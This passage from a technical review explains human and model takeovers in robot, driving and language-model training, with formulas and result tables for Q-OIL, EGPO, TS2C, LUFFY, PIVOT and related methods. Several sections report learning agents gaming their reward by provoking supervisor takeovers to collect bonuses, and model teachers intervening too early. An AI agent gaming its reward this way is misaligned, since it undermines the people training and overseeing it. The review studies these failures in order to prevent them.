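To judge these actions, Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a reference policy for each task, rewarding it only for success. Its critic gives a value Q\* for each action and V\* for each state. V\* is about γⁿ for a state from which the reference policy needs n steps to finish.

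The study first compared the value of the robot's action with that of the best action in the same state. The ratio was nearly the same whether or not a person was taking over. The change in V\* over the preceding steps separated the two cases much better, because takeovers tended to follow a stretch in which V\* had levelled off or fallen. This pattern held for every participant and task. Suppose a gripper hovers around a can without grasping it. Each movement wastes only a step or two, so no single action looks bad enough to correct, but the lack of progress is obvious.

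However, according to the paper, the participants intervened when they judged the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the experimenters told them to do this, the result partly reflects the instructions.

To measure the quality of the corrections, Teegavarapu and colleagues converted Q-values back into steps and calculated

(steps to the goal after the chosen action) / (steps to the goal after the best action)

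The average ratio was 3.16 for actions during takeovers and 1.91 for demonstrations recorded in advance. A ratio exaggerates small errors near the goal. An action that adds four steps scores 3 if the goal is two steps away, but 1.04 if it is 100 steps away. A second measure, applied to whole takeovers, avoids this problem. In 30% of takeovers, the arm ended up further from the goal than it had been at the start.

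The person's action had a higher Q\* than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. In the rest, PVP's fixed labels would have ranked the two actions in the wrong order.

The people also seemed to solve the tasks differently from the robot. In the states where they had intervened, the fully trained policy would have taken other actions, which had higher values under the reference critic. Yet people and policies both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time. Teegavarapu and colleagues concluded that people and policies often used different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. This is their least certain finding, because a lower value could also mean that people carried out the same solution more slowly, and the reference critic may underrate a grasp that its own policy seldom tried.

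### Other evidence on when people step in

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used a much larger sample of 120 people, who supervised a real robot arm placing blocks in matching holes and corrected it 3,585 times by pushing it. A neural network predicted the timing of these corrections better from seven features of the arm's motion than from one measure of its efficiency. Removing distance to the goal from the seven features improved the predictions for most groups of corrections, which suggests that people were not simply tracking how close the arm was to the goal.

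Wang and colleagues also concluded that people consider the robot's recent history, as the Q-OIL study found. Their comparison does not test this directly, because both versions of the network received the whole motion up to that point. The arm also followed planned paths instead of learning, so it may have stalled less often than a half-trained robot.

Experience also affects when people intervene. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels. They could help it once per mission by giving it a point to drive to. Novices stepped in early, often because the robot had stopped or was close to a wall, while experienced operators gave it more time to free itself. The robot did not explore a significantly larger area with a novice's help than it did alone, although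 novices were as confident in their decisions as experienced operators. Only five participants were experienced, but the differences suggest that results from eight trained operators may not apply to people new to robots.

### A simulated supervisor based on progress

Researchers often use programs instead of people in these experiments because, as Cai and colleagues explain, human trials take a lot of time and their results vary widely. The choice of program can favour a particular method, as it may have done in the simulated tests of RLIF and MILE.

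The simulated supervisor in the Q-OIL study, the *progress-aware model* (PAM), takes over with probability

α if V\*(now) − V\*(k steps ago) < δ, and β otherwise

Teegavarapu and colleagues chose the window k and the threshold δ that best predicted human interventions, and used the same values for all tasks and participants. The fitted values were k = 9, δ = −0.158, α = 0.60 and β = 0.38.

Because the threshold is negative, stalling requires V\* to drop by more than 0.158 within nine steps, for example from 0.50 to 0.34, and a pause does not count. With γ = 0.99, this is like going from 69 steps away from the goal to 107, as might happen when the arm drops an object. The fitted model therefore responds more to setbacks than to plateaus, although plateaus also preceded human takeovers. Both probabilities are well above 20%, the share of steps that people controlled. If the program makes this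 decision at every step, it takes over far more readily than people did.

The table shows how well three models predicted human interventions. *Precision* is the share of predicted interventions that happened, and *recall* is the share of actual interventions that the model predicted.

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 8% | 8% |
| Value of the current action | 11% | 45% |
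| Progress (PAM) | 18% | 61% |

PAM did best, but more than four in five of its predictions were false alarms. Judging by these figures, it predicted an intervention at about 29% of steps, whereas people intervened at about 8%. Some error is unavoidable because people are inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues found that the same operator often chose a different moment to intervene when watching the same recording again.

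Once PAM takes over, a half-trained policy with a success rate of about 50% to 70% supplies the corrective actions. The length of each takeover comes from the shortest 75% of human takeovers. The simulation therefore leaves out the longest takeovers, which can inflate a critic's values in HIL-SERL. It also does not include a distracted supervisor like the one simulated by Zhu and colleagues, who reacts only to critical errors or not at all.

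### How much the perfect ranking proves

A simulated supervisor that predicts individual interventions poorly can still show which learning method works best. To test this, Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people train robots with six methods and ranked the methods by final success rate. They then repeated the experiment with each of the three simulated supervisors.

They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation. For six methods, it is

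ρ = 1 − Σd² / 35

where d is the difference between a method's two ranks. PAM reproduced the human ranking exactly, so ρ was 1. The other two supervisors agreed with it less well. Supervisors that judged single actions, as in the model by Luo and colleagues, made HG-DAgger look better and HIL-SERL worse, while random takeovers made HIL-SERL look better.

If all 720 possible orders were equally likely, a perfect match would have a 1 in 720 chance of occurring. But some of the order was easy to predict. HIL-SERL and RLIF also both failed to learn in the time available with human supervisors, so which of them came last could have depended on luck. Swapping two neighbouring methods would lower ρ to 0.94. ρ also depends only on the order of the methods, so it would still be 1 if every simulated success rate were wrong but the order were right.

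Teegavarapu and colleagues had fitted k and δ to the timing of interventions, not to the ranking, so the fitting did not guarantee the match. However, they had also matched the quality of the simulated corrections to human results, and all the tasks came from Robomimic. The test therefore supports using PAM to compare similar methods on similar tasks, but it is weak evidence about other robots, inexperienced supervisors or a new type of algorithm.

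Research on another kind of simulated person suggests the same conclusion. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) used simulated users to train an assistant to ask clarifying questions, and the assistant learned strategies that were useful with real people. But real users answered fewer questions from the trained assistant, an effect that the simulation's model of impatience was not designed to capture.

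### Why the bonus needs two critics

If human corrections are useful on average but often clumsy, a robot should try them but not be required to copy them. Q-OIL therefore adds a bonus b to the task reward at every step under human control. This bonus resembles R-MAX's optimism about untried actions.

With only one critic, this bonus would reward the mistakes that lead to takeovers. Suppose that b = 0.5 and γ = 0.99. The robot makes a mistake, a person takes over for one step, and the attempt then fails, so there is no task reward. The person's step is worth 0.5. Once the policy has learned to choose the person's action in that state, the TD target for the robot's mistake is

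0 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495

The robot gets no bonus for the mistake itself, but the bonuses add up over a longer takeover, so the robot could learn to provoke takeovers, as the agent did in the preliminary experiment for PVP.

Q-OIL prevents this by training two critics with different targets:

task critic: r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

optimistic critic: r + b · I + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

As before, I is 1 during a takeover. Both targets use the task critic's value for the next state, so the bonus cannot spread to earlier states.

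| Step | Single critic | Task critic | Optimistic critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's mistake | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |
| Person's correction | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The policy learns from the optimistic critic and from a small imitation loss on the person's actions:

L_actor = −Q_opt(s, a_π) − 0.1 · log π(a_h | s)

where a_π is an action from the current policy. Setting b to 0 turns Q-OIL into BC+RL, an existing approach that combines behaviour cloning with off-policy reinforcement learning.

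### How long the bonus lasts

Averaging the optimistic target over all records of the same action in the same state gives

Q_opt(s, a) = Q_task(s, a) + b · p(s, a)

where p is the share of those records in which a person was in control. If a person has made a movement 10 times and the robot later makes it 30 times, p is 0.25 and a quarter of the bonus remains.

Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that the bonus disappears by itself as takeovers become rarer. The formula shows that this happens only for actions the robot adopts, while an action that only people have taken keeps its full bonus. This does little harm at the usual setting of b = 0.025, because the policy would prefer a person's worse action only if the difference were less than 0.025, which near the goal equals a delay of two or three steps. The imitation loss has a fixed weight, so it can keep holding the policy back slightly.

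Earlier work had found that human feedback is more useful for choosing actions than for changing the values that TD learning passes on. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) trained a model of a person's approval and tested four ways of combining it with reinforcement learning on two simple control tasks, driving a car up a hill and balancing a pole. Adding the predicted approval to the reward worked worst. One of the two best techniques added it to the Q-values only during action selection, and the formula for Q_opt has the same form.

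Two methods separate exploration from the task more completely by training two policies. In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (2021), one policy explores with a bonus and the other learns from the resulting data using only the task reward. *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also trains the task policy without the bonus, but combines both policies to choose actions during training. Q-OIL has only one policy, so any remaining bonus can affect the robot's final behaviour.

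Experiments confirmed that the second critic was necessary. Teegavarapu and colleagues varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5 on the Robomimic tasks, with PAM as the supervisor. With one critic, success fell as the bonus increased, but with two it stayed stable. In a 20-by-20 grid, the single critic overestimated the value of every visited square and the agent got stuck, whereas the agent with two critics reached the goal.

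The quality of the corrections still mattered. When the simulated supervisor's policy always succeeded, most methods learned quickly and HG-DAgger was competitive. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest supervisors, which succeeded in 42% to 58% of attempts, depending on the task.

### Training with people and real robots

For the ranking, four people each trained six methods on two simulated tasks, for 48 runs in total. The methods were Q-OIL with and without the imitation loss, BC+RL, HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL and RLIF. Q-OIL had the highest success rate and needed fewer interventions than the existing methods. The imitation loss made learning faster and more consistent on the longer task.

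HG-DAgger learned something useful but copied too many poor corrections. HIL-SERL and RLIF did not learn the tasks, but each run lasted only 8,000 or 12,000 steps, compared with 32,000 for HIL-SERL's original memory card task. The trials therefore show that Q-OIL learns faster, but not that it would stay ahead with longer training.

One person then supervised a real Franka arm on three tasks: putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. Q-OIL's success rates were 10% to 50% higher than those of the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort. On average, it also completed the tasks 90% more often per 1,000 steps. Each test had only 20 episodes for the pen task and 10 for each of the others, so the smallest differences could be just one or two attempts. Because there was only one supervisor, the study also couldn't measure how much the results would vary between people.

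The final experiments used a two-armed robot with a pretrained VLA model. The experimenters fine-tuned the model on 25 demonstrations per task, then froze it and trained a small additional policy to adjust its actions. In the first task, the robot had to pick up a bottle and put it in the side pocket of a backpack. In the second, it had to pick up a test tube of coffee beans and pour at least half of them into a beaker. The experimenters compared Q-OIL with BC+RL, which differed only in lacking the bonus and the extra critic.

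| Task | Test episodes | Success, BC+RL | Success, Q-OIL | Human control, BC+RL | Human control, Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle into backpack | 30 | 0% | 50% | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pouring beans | 10 | 30% | 70% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

Both methods improved on the pretrained model in the first part of each task, picking up the bottle or handing over the tube. Q-OIL's advantage was in the harder part that followed. Teegavarapu and colleagues suggest that the bonus led the robot to explore around the person's corrections in that part, for example while stretching the pocket open.

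On the backpack task, the gap between 15 successes and none is too large to be due to luck in the test episodes. On the pouring task, the gap is seven successes to three, and one at least that large would occur about 18% of the time if the two policies were equally good. The backpack results appear to come from one training run per method, with 17 takeovers for Q-OIL and 36 for BC+RL, so repeating the training could produce a different gap.

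## Corrections from another model instead of a person

The Q-OIL study used simulated supervisors to compare learning methods. A trained model can also replace the human supervisor. The learned blocker for Atari games could only reject actions, but models in later systems also supply the corrective action. Such a model does not tire and can rate the learner's action at every step. But somebody has to train it first, and the learner may inherit its mistakes.

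### A trained driver as the instructor

Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, supervised a learner in the MetaDrive simulator with a driving policy that they had already trained by reinforcement learning. In their method, EGPO, this expert policy E assigns a probability to the learner's proposed action a. The car then executes

a if E(a | s) ≥ η, and otherwise an action drawn from E

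Suppose that behind the van the expert steers left with probability 0.80, hesitates with probability 0.18 and holds straight with probability 0.02. With η = 0.05, the learner may hesitate, but the expert takes over if the learner tries to hold straight.

The learner receives a task reward. During takeovers, EGPO also lowers the value of the learner's action and raises the value of the expert's, as HACO later did. A penalty on takeovers grows while the number of takeovers per drive is above a set limit and shrinks when it is below. The table shows results on 50 test scenes, where the learner drove without the expert's help. The safety cost rises by 1 with each crash.

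| Method | Test success | Safety cost per drive |
|---|---|---|
| The expert itself | 86% | 1.26 |
| EGPO | 85% | 0.56 |
| SAC with a penalty for crashes | 68% | 8.68 |
| DAgger | 66% | 0.67 |
| Behaviour cloning | 57% | 0.13 |
| EGPO without task reward | 79% | 0.43 |
| EGPO with takeovers based on distance to cars and road edge | 57% | 0.91 |
| EGPO without the takeover penalty | 0% | 1.00 |

Without the penalty, the learner provoked takeovers at the edge of the road, as HACO's agent did without its takeover cost.

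EGPO trained for about 200,000 steps, or 11 hours of driving, not counting the expert's training, which used 160,000 steps per batch. The method also depends on a good expert. With experts that succeeded in only 60% or 30% of drives, the learner had more accidents during training and earned less reward afterwards. In a small trial on one map, a person replaced the expert, and the learner reached 90% success in 15,000 steps, compared with 185,000 for SAC with a safety constraint.

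### Learning from a weaker teacher

EGPO's rule rejects any action that the expert would rarely take, even a good one. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a cautious teacher that always stays behind a slow car. If the student pulls out to overtake, the teacher takes control and follows the car again, so the student never passes it.

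Their method, Teacher-Student Shared Control (TS2C), compares values instead of actions. The teacher takes over if

V_teacher(s) − Q_teacher(s, a_student) > ε

V_teacher(s) is the expected return if the teacher drives from state s onwards. If the expected return is 80 for following the slow car and 79.95 for pulling out, a teacher with a tolerance ε of 0.1 lets the student pull out. Q_teacher is the expected return of an action if the teacher drives again from the next step, so the rule permits any action from which the teacher could recover with little loss of return. The student can chain many such actions into a manoeuvre that the teacher would never carry out.

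The small losses can add up. Xue and colleagues proved that the return of the shared driving is at most (1 − β)ε / (1 − γ) below the teacher's, where β is a weighted takeover rate. With β = 0.2, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this allows a loss of up to 8. There is no matching limit on how far the return can rise above the teacher's.

TS2C estimates the values with several networks trained on the teacher's own drives, and the teacher also takes over when their estimates differ widely. The student learns from the task reward, minus a penalty for the step before each takeover.

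Xue and colleagues tested teachers of high, medium and low skill in MetaDrive. TS2C students reached about the same performance with all three within 200,000 steps, surpassing the weaker teachers. EGPO students did much worse with the weaker teachers. TS2C also had fewer accidents during training. It beat SAC in three other simulated control tasks, but EGPO did best at balancing a pendulum. TS2C needs a task reward because the teacher's value estimates depend on it.

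### Choosing the kind of help

*UniIntervene++* takes most of the work of supervising a HIL-SERL robot away from the human operator. A network called the scheduler chooses which of three controllers moves the arm:

- the policy in training
- *trajectory correction*, which steers the gripper to a reachable point on a successful demonstration
- *CodePolicy*, a program for the task that estimates where the objects are and combines ready-made movements

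The chosen controller runs for k steps, until it finishes or its time is up, and the scheduler then chooses again. It learns the value of each choice by TD learning, with the target

R + γᵏ max Q(next state, next controller)

R is the task reward earned during the k steps, minus one penalty for using assistance and another for taking a long time. The scheduler therefore uses a single set of values to learn when to step in, what to do and when to return control.

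If CodePolicy works well early on, the scheduler could keep choosing it, and the learned policy would never get to practise. So at intervals, the robot runs the learned policy without assistance for a set number of steps. The policy passes if it makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. After several passes in a row, these unassisted periods become longer. All assisted steps go into both of HIL-SERL's buffers, as human corrections do.

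The tasks were moving a ring, inserting a tube, inserting a USB plug, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. The table shows averages over the five tasks, with 60 test attempts each. AutoSERL uses a single demonstration to recover from errors, and UniIntervene is an earlier version whose recovery behaviour stays fixed during training.

| Method | Test success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
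| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

The reduction in human control is much larger than the gain in success, which was 18 more successes in 300 attempts. The robot still had assistance in 56% of training steps, nearly all of it automated. A person also had to stand by to prevent accidents, mostly early in training. The intervention rate excludes this time and the work of setting up CodePolicy.

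On the ring task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from 0% to 88%. Replacing the scheduler with random choices at fixed probabilities lowered success to 75%. Removing trajectory correction lowered it to 50%, and removing CodePolicy lowered it to 0% because the robot then had almost no successes to learn from. Much of the saving therefore depends on having a program that can already do most of the task. Such a program can also fail, for example by misjudging an object's position. On the whiteboard task, the new system succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 90% for UniIntervene.

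### Why a language model can get stuck

Language models can also train with a supervising model. A language model writes its answer one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The state is the question plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. For math problems, a program can check the final answer and give a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.

A common training method, *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), is a policy-gradient method without a critic. The model answers each question several times, and every token in answer i gets the advantage

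A_i = r_i − (average reward of the group)

Some versions also divide this by the group's standard deviation. Without that division, if two of eight answers are correct, their tokens get an advantage of 0.75 and the other answers' tokens get −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens often. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a model with four billion parameters 32 attempts at each problem in a standard training set, and it failed every attempt on more than half of the problems.

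### LUFFY: adding a stronger model's solution

In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) grouped seven of the learner's own answers to each question with one solution by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. If all seven are wrong, the group's average reward is 1/8, so the teacher's solution gets an advantage of 0.875 and the learner's answers get −0.125. If all seven are right, every advantage is 0. The teacher's influence on each question therefore fades as the learner improves, without a schedule like DAPG's.

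Because the learner did not write the teacher's solution, a policy gradient normally multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of the learner's probability for it to the teacher's. This method, LUFFY, sets the teacher's probability to 1, which avoids having to calculate it. The weight is then the learner's own probability π, so the learner mainly reinforces tokens it would have written anyway. LUFFY corrects this by replacing π in the training objective with π / (π + 0.1). The weight on each token's gradient becomes

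0.1π / (π + 0.1)²

This raises the weight of a token with a probability of 1% from 0.01 to 0.083 and lowers the weight of a token with a probability of 90% from 0.90 to 0.09.

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, it scored 50.1 with LUFFY and 45.5 with reinforcement learning alone. Imitating the teacher before reinforcement learning gave 48.2, while adding an ordinary imitation loss during reinforcement learning gave only 40.1. Without the reweighting, the model improved quickly at first but ended up level with reinforcement learning alone. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, LUFFY scored 57.8, hardly more than the 57.3 for reinforcement learning alone.

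LUFFY was most useful on hard problems. Llama-3.1-8B's reward on a difficult training set fell to zero without guidance but rose steadily with it. However, *RePO* (2026) found that LUFFY often made training unstable, particularly on hard problems, and attributed this to differences between the two models' vocabularies.

### Hints and partial solutions

Other methods help the learner reach a correct answer without training it to copy the teacher. POPE gives the learner a hard question and the opening of a reference solution, which may be human-written. The learner completes the solution but is never trained to reproduce the opening. It also practises on the question alone, and Qu and colleagues found that skills learned with the opening carried over to questions without it. On recent mathematics competitions, the model solved up to 58% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 48% before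 training.

A model can learn from a teacher no stronger than itself. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, let a model attempt each hard problem until it succeeded once, then used openings from these rare successes to train the same model. The model reached a given training reward twice as fast as one that first imitated the successful solutions, even counting the computation used to find them. It could also learn to reject a poor strategy in an opening. In *InT* (2026), a model locates the error in its own failed solution, proposes a correction and trains on it before reinforcement learning begins.

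*MENTOR* (Yue, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides help only if all four of the learner's attempts fail. Several copies of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, then look for the misunderstanding behind the failures, write a hint and revise it if it is too vague or gives away the answer. The learner tries again with the hint, and the GRPO loss stays the same. A learner with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 52.2% on mathematics problems with MENTOR, compared with 43.6% with GRPO, 46.2% with LUFFY and 47.2% with Scaf-GRPO, which uses hints written in advance. These averages appear to be weighted by number of questions, and more than 70% of the questions come from the same collection as the training problems, so the results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar problems.

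A hint can also be too strong. If each of G attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is 8% for p = 0.01, 99% for p = 0.5 and 34% for p = 0.95. A hint that almost guarantees success thus removes much of the learning signal it was meant to create. It may also fail to improve the learner's unaided answers. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that these improve most when the successful solution found with the hint would still have been likely without it.

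In *AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model reads the learner's attempts at regular intervals throughout training, writes general strategies and hints for single problems, and withdraws those no longer needed. It tests each general strategy on separate tasks before using it. Compared with the same training without hints, success rose by 7.2 percentage points in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and by up to 2 points in mathematics. Removing the tests lowered success in ALFWorld by 14.1 points, which made it worse than with no hints. A fixed set of published hints also did worse than no hints, by 8.1 points.

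### PIVOT: taking over in the middle of an answer

The closest equivalent to a takeover is PIVOT, by Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOT*. The learner writes the first 512 tokens of an answer, the teacher continues for up to several thousand tokens, and the learner then finishes. Two of the eight answers in each group include such a takeover. The policy minimises

L_GRPO + β · KL(learner, teacher)

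with a small further term that keeps it close to its starting point. The KL term is an imitation loss that applies only to the tokens the teacher wrote, and its weight β falls from 0.1 to 0 during training.

Yang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on three logic puzzles and a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The teacher was Qwen3-4B-Thinking. KDRL, one of the other methods, applies an imitation loss to the learner's own answers, without takeovers. The table shows the average success rate per attempt, measured without the teacher's help.

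| Method | Survo | Minesweeper | Kakurasu | Hard mathematics | AIME 2025 competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 5.0% | 49.2% |
| GRPO alone | 0.1% | 1.9% | 0% | 20.7% | 49.7% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 39.8% | 13.4% | 1.4% | 8.8% | 49.2% |
| LUFFY | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0% | 16.7% | 46.9% |
| POPE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0% | 22.1% | 46.6% |
| KDRL | 41.7% | 13.9% | 2.9% | 17.1% | 43.4% |
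| PIVOT | 72.9% | 25.4% | 8.4% | 23.1% | 52.1% |

PIVOT's advantage is large on the puzzles, which the learner could almost never solve at first, and small in mathematics. The learner did worse on the AIME 2025 problems after training with LUFFY, POPE or KDRL than before.

Both the takeover and the imitation loss mattered. On Survo, openings taken from correct solutions left success at 0.14% when the learner did not train on them, and adding an imitation loss on the openings raised it to 59%. KDRL's weakness was that its teacher often gave contradictory guidance after a mistake, partly correcting the error and partly continuing the flawed argument.

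The timing ablations support DAgger's argument for correcting a learner in states it has reached itself. On Minesweeper, success was 14.8% when the teacher wrote the beginning and 19.3% when the teacher took over after the learner's first 512 tokens. Replacing those 512 tokens with the teacher's text lowered performance substantially. When the teacher waited for 2,048 tokens, success was 12.5%, partly because the learner then ran out of space to finish.

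A few long takeovers worked better than many short ones, unlike in HACO. With the same total number of teacher tokens, two takeovers per group gave 50.7% on Survo and eight gave 33.5%. These ablations used a different form of the KL loss from the runs in the table. A larger, 30-billion-parameter teacher raised success on Minesweeper from 19.3% to 40.1%.

### How far the comparison with takeovers goes

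In PIVOT, as on a robot, the learner reaches a situation through its own actions, the teacher temporarily takes control, and the learner continues from where the teacher stops. Crediting rescues is also a problem here, because GRPO gives all tokens in an answer the same advantage. If the teacher repairs a mistake and the answer is correct, the learner is rewarded for the mistake too. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that reweighting tokens does not undo the teacher's changes to the text before them.

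PIVOT's takeovers come at a fixed point, whether or not anything has gone wrong, so their timing does not reflect the kind of judgement that RLIF uses. *UOPD* (2026) is closer to EGPO because its teacher steps in where the teacher has little confidence in the learner's action, which worked better than stepping in at random. LUFFY's solutions are demonstrations, since they do not interrupt the learner. A hint changes the learner's state but leaves every action to the learner.

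Text also has an advantage over driving because a computer can return to any earlier point and try both continuations, including the one the teacher rejected. The survey describes a method, FTB, that compares the learner's continuations this way and keeps only the teacher's more helpful passages, though it judges them by the teacher's preferences.

A wrong answer in a mathematics exercise harms nobody, so the teacher can wait until the learner has failed. *More Than One Teacher* (2025) replaces some of the learner's answers with solutions from several teachers, but only if none of the learner's answers is correct. *DiffGate* (2026) applies guidance only to failed answers, most strongly when every answer in the group has failed. Its training took about as long as with GRPO. Waiting for repeated failures would not work in a task such as driving, where each failure could be a crash.

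### What a model teacher passes on

The teacher model may be unable to solve a task. In *MAG* (2026), which trained an agent to use websites, GPT-5.5 solved only 139 of the 407 training tasks when given two attempts at each, so it produced no successful example for the other 268. Both MAG and LUFFY discard solutions that fail an automatic check. In mathematics, this check covers only the final answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning and the right result can still be kept as an example to imitate.

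Model teachers also tend to interrupt too soon. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), language models watched a student model solve problems and stepped in about 90% of the time, typically 18% of the way through the student's reasoning. The student would have solved 43% of the problems without help. When the teachers knew the correct answer, they waited until 56% of the way through on average and seldom interrupted a student that was going to succeed. Human teachers also waited longer. The interventions helped the student somewhat on the current problem but did not reliably improve its performance on new ones.

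A teacher may also rely on information that the student lacks. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) describes a simulated walking task in which the teacher saw the full state and the student saw only part of it. The student could not imitate the teacher, and a method designed to ignore unhelpful teachers did no better than plain reinforcement learning.

Even good advice can be wrong for a particular learner. Suppose a learner starts half its solutions with algebra, which it completes correctly 40% of the time, and half with a geometric argument, which it completes correctly 10% of the time. Its success rate is 25%. If it copies a teacher that chooses geometry 90% of the time, its success rate drops to 13%, although the teacher may complete such arguments easily. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that moving towards the teacher's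 next choice need not raise the learner's reward, because the learner has to complete the solution. In *Residual Advantage* (2026), extra training on the teacher's preferred tokens made learners that also trained with an automatic checker worse, possibly because it limited their exploration.
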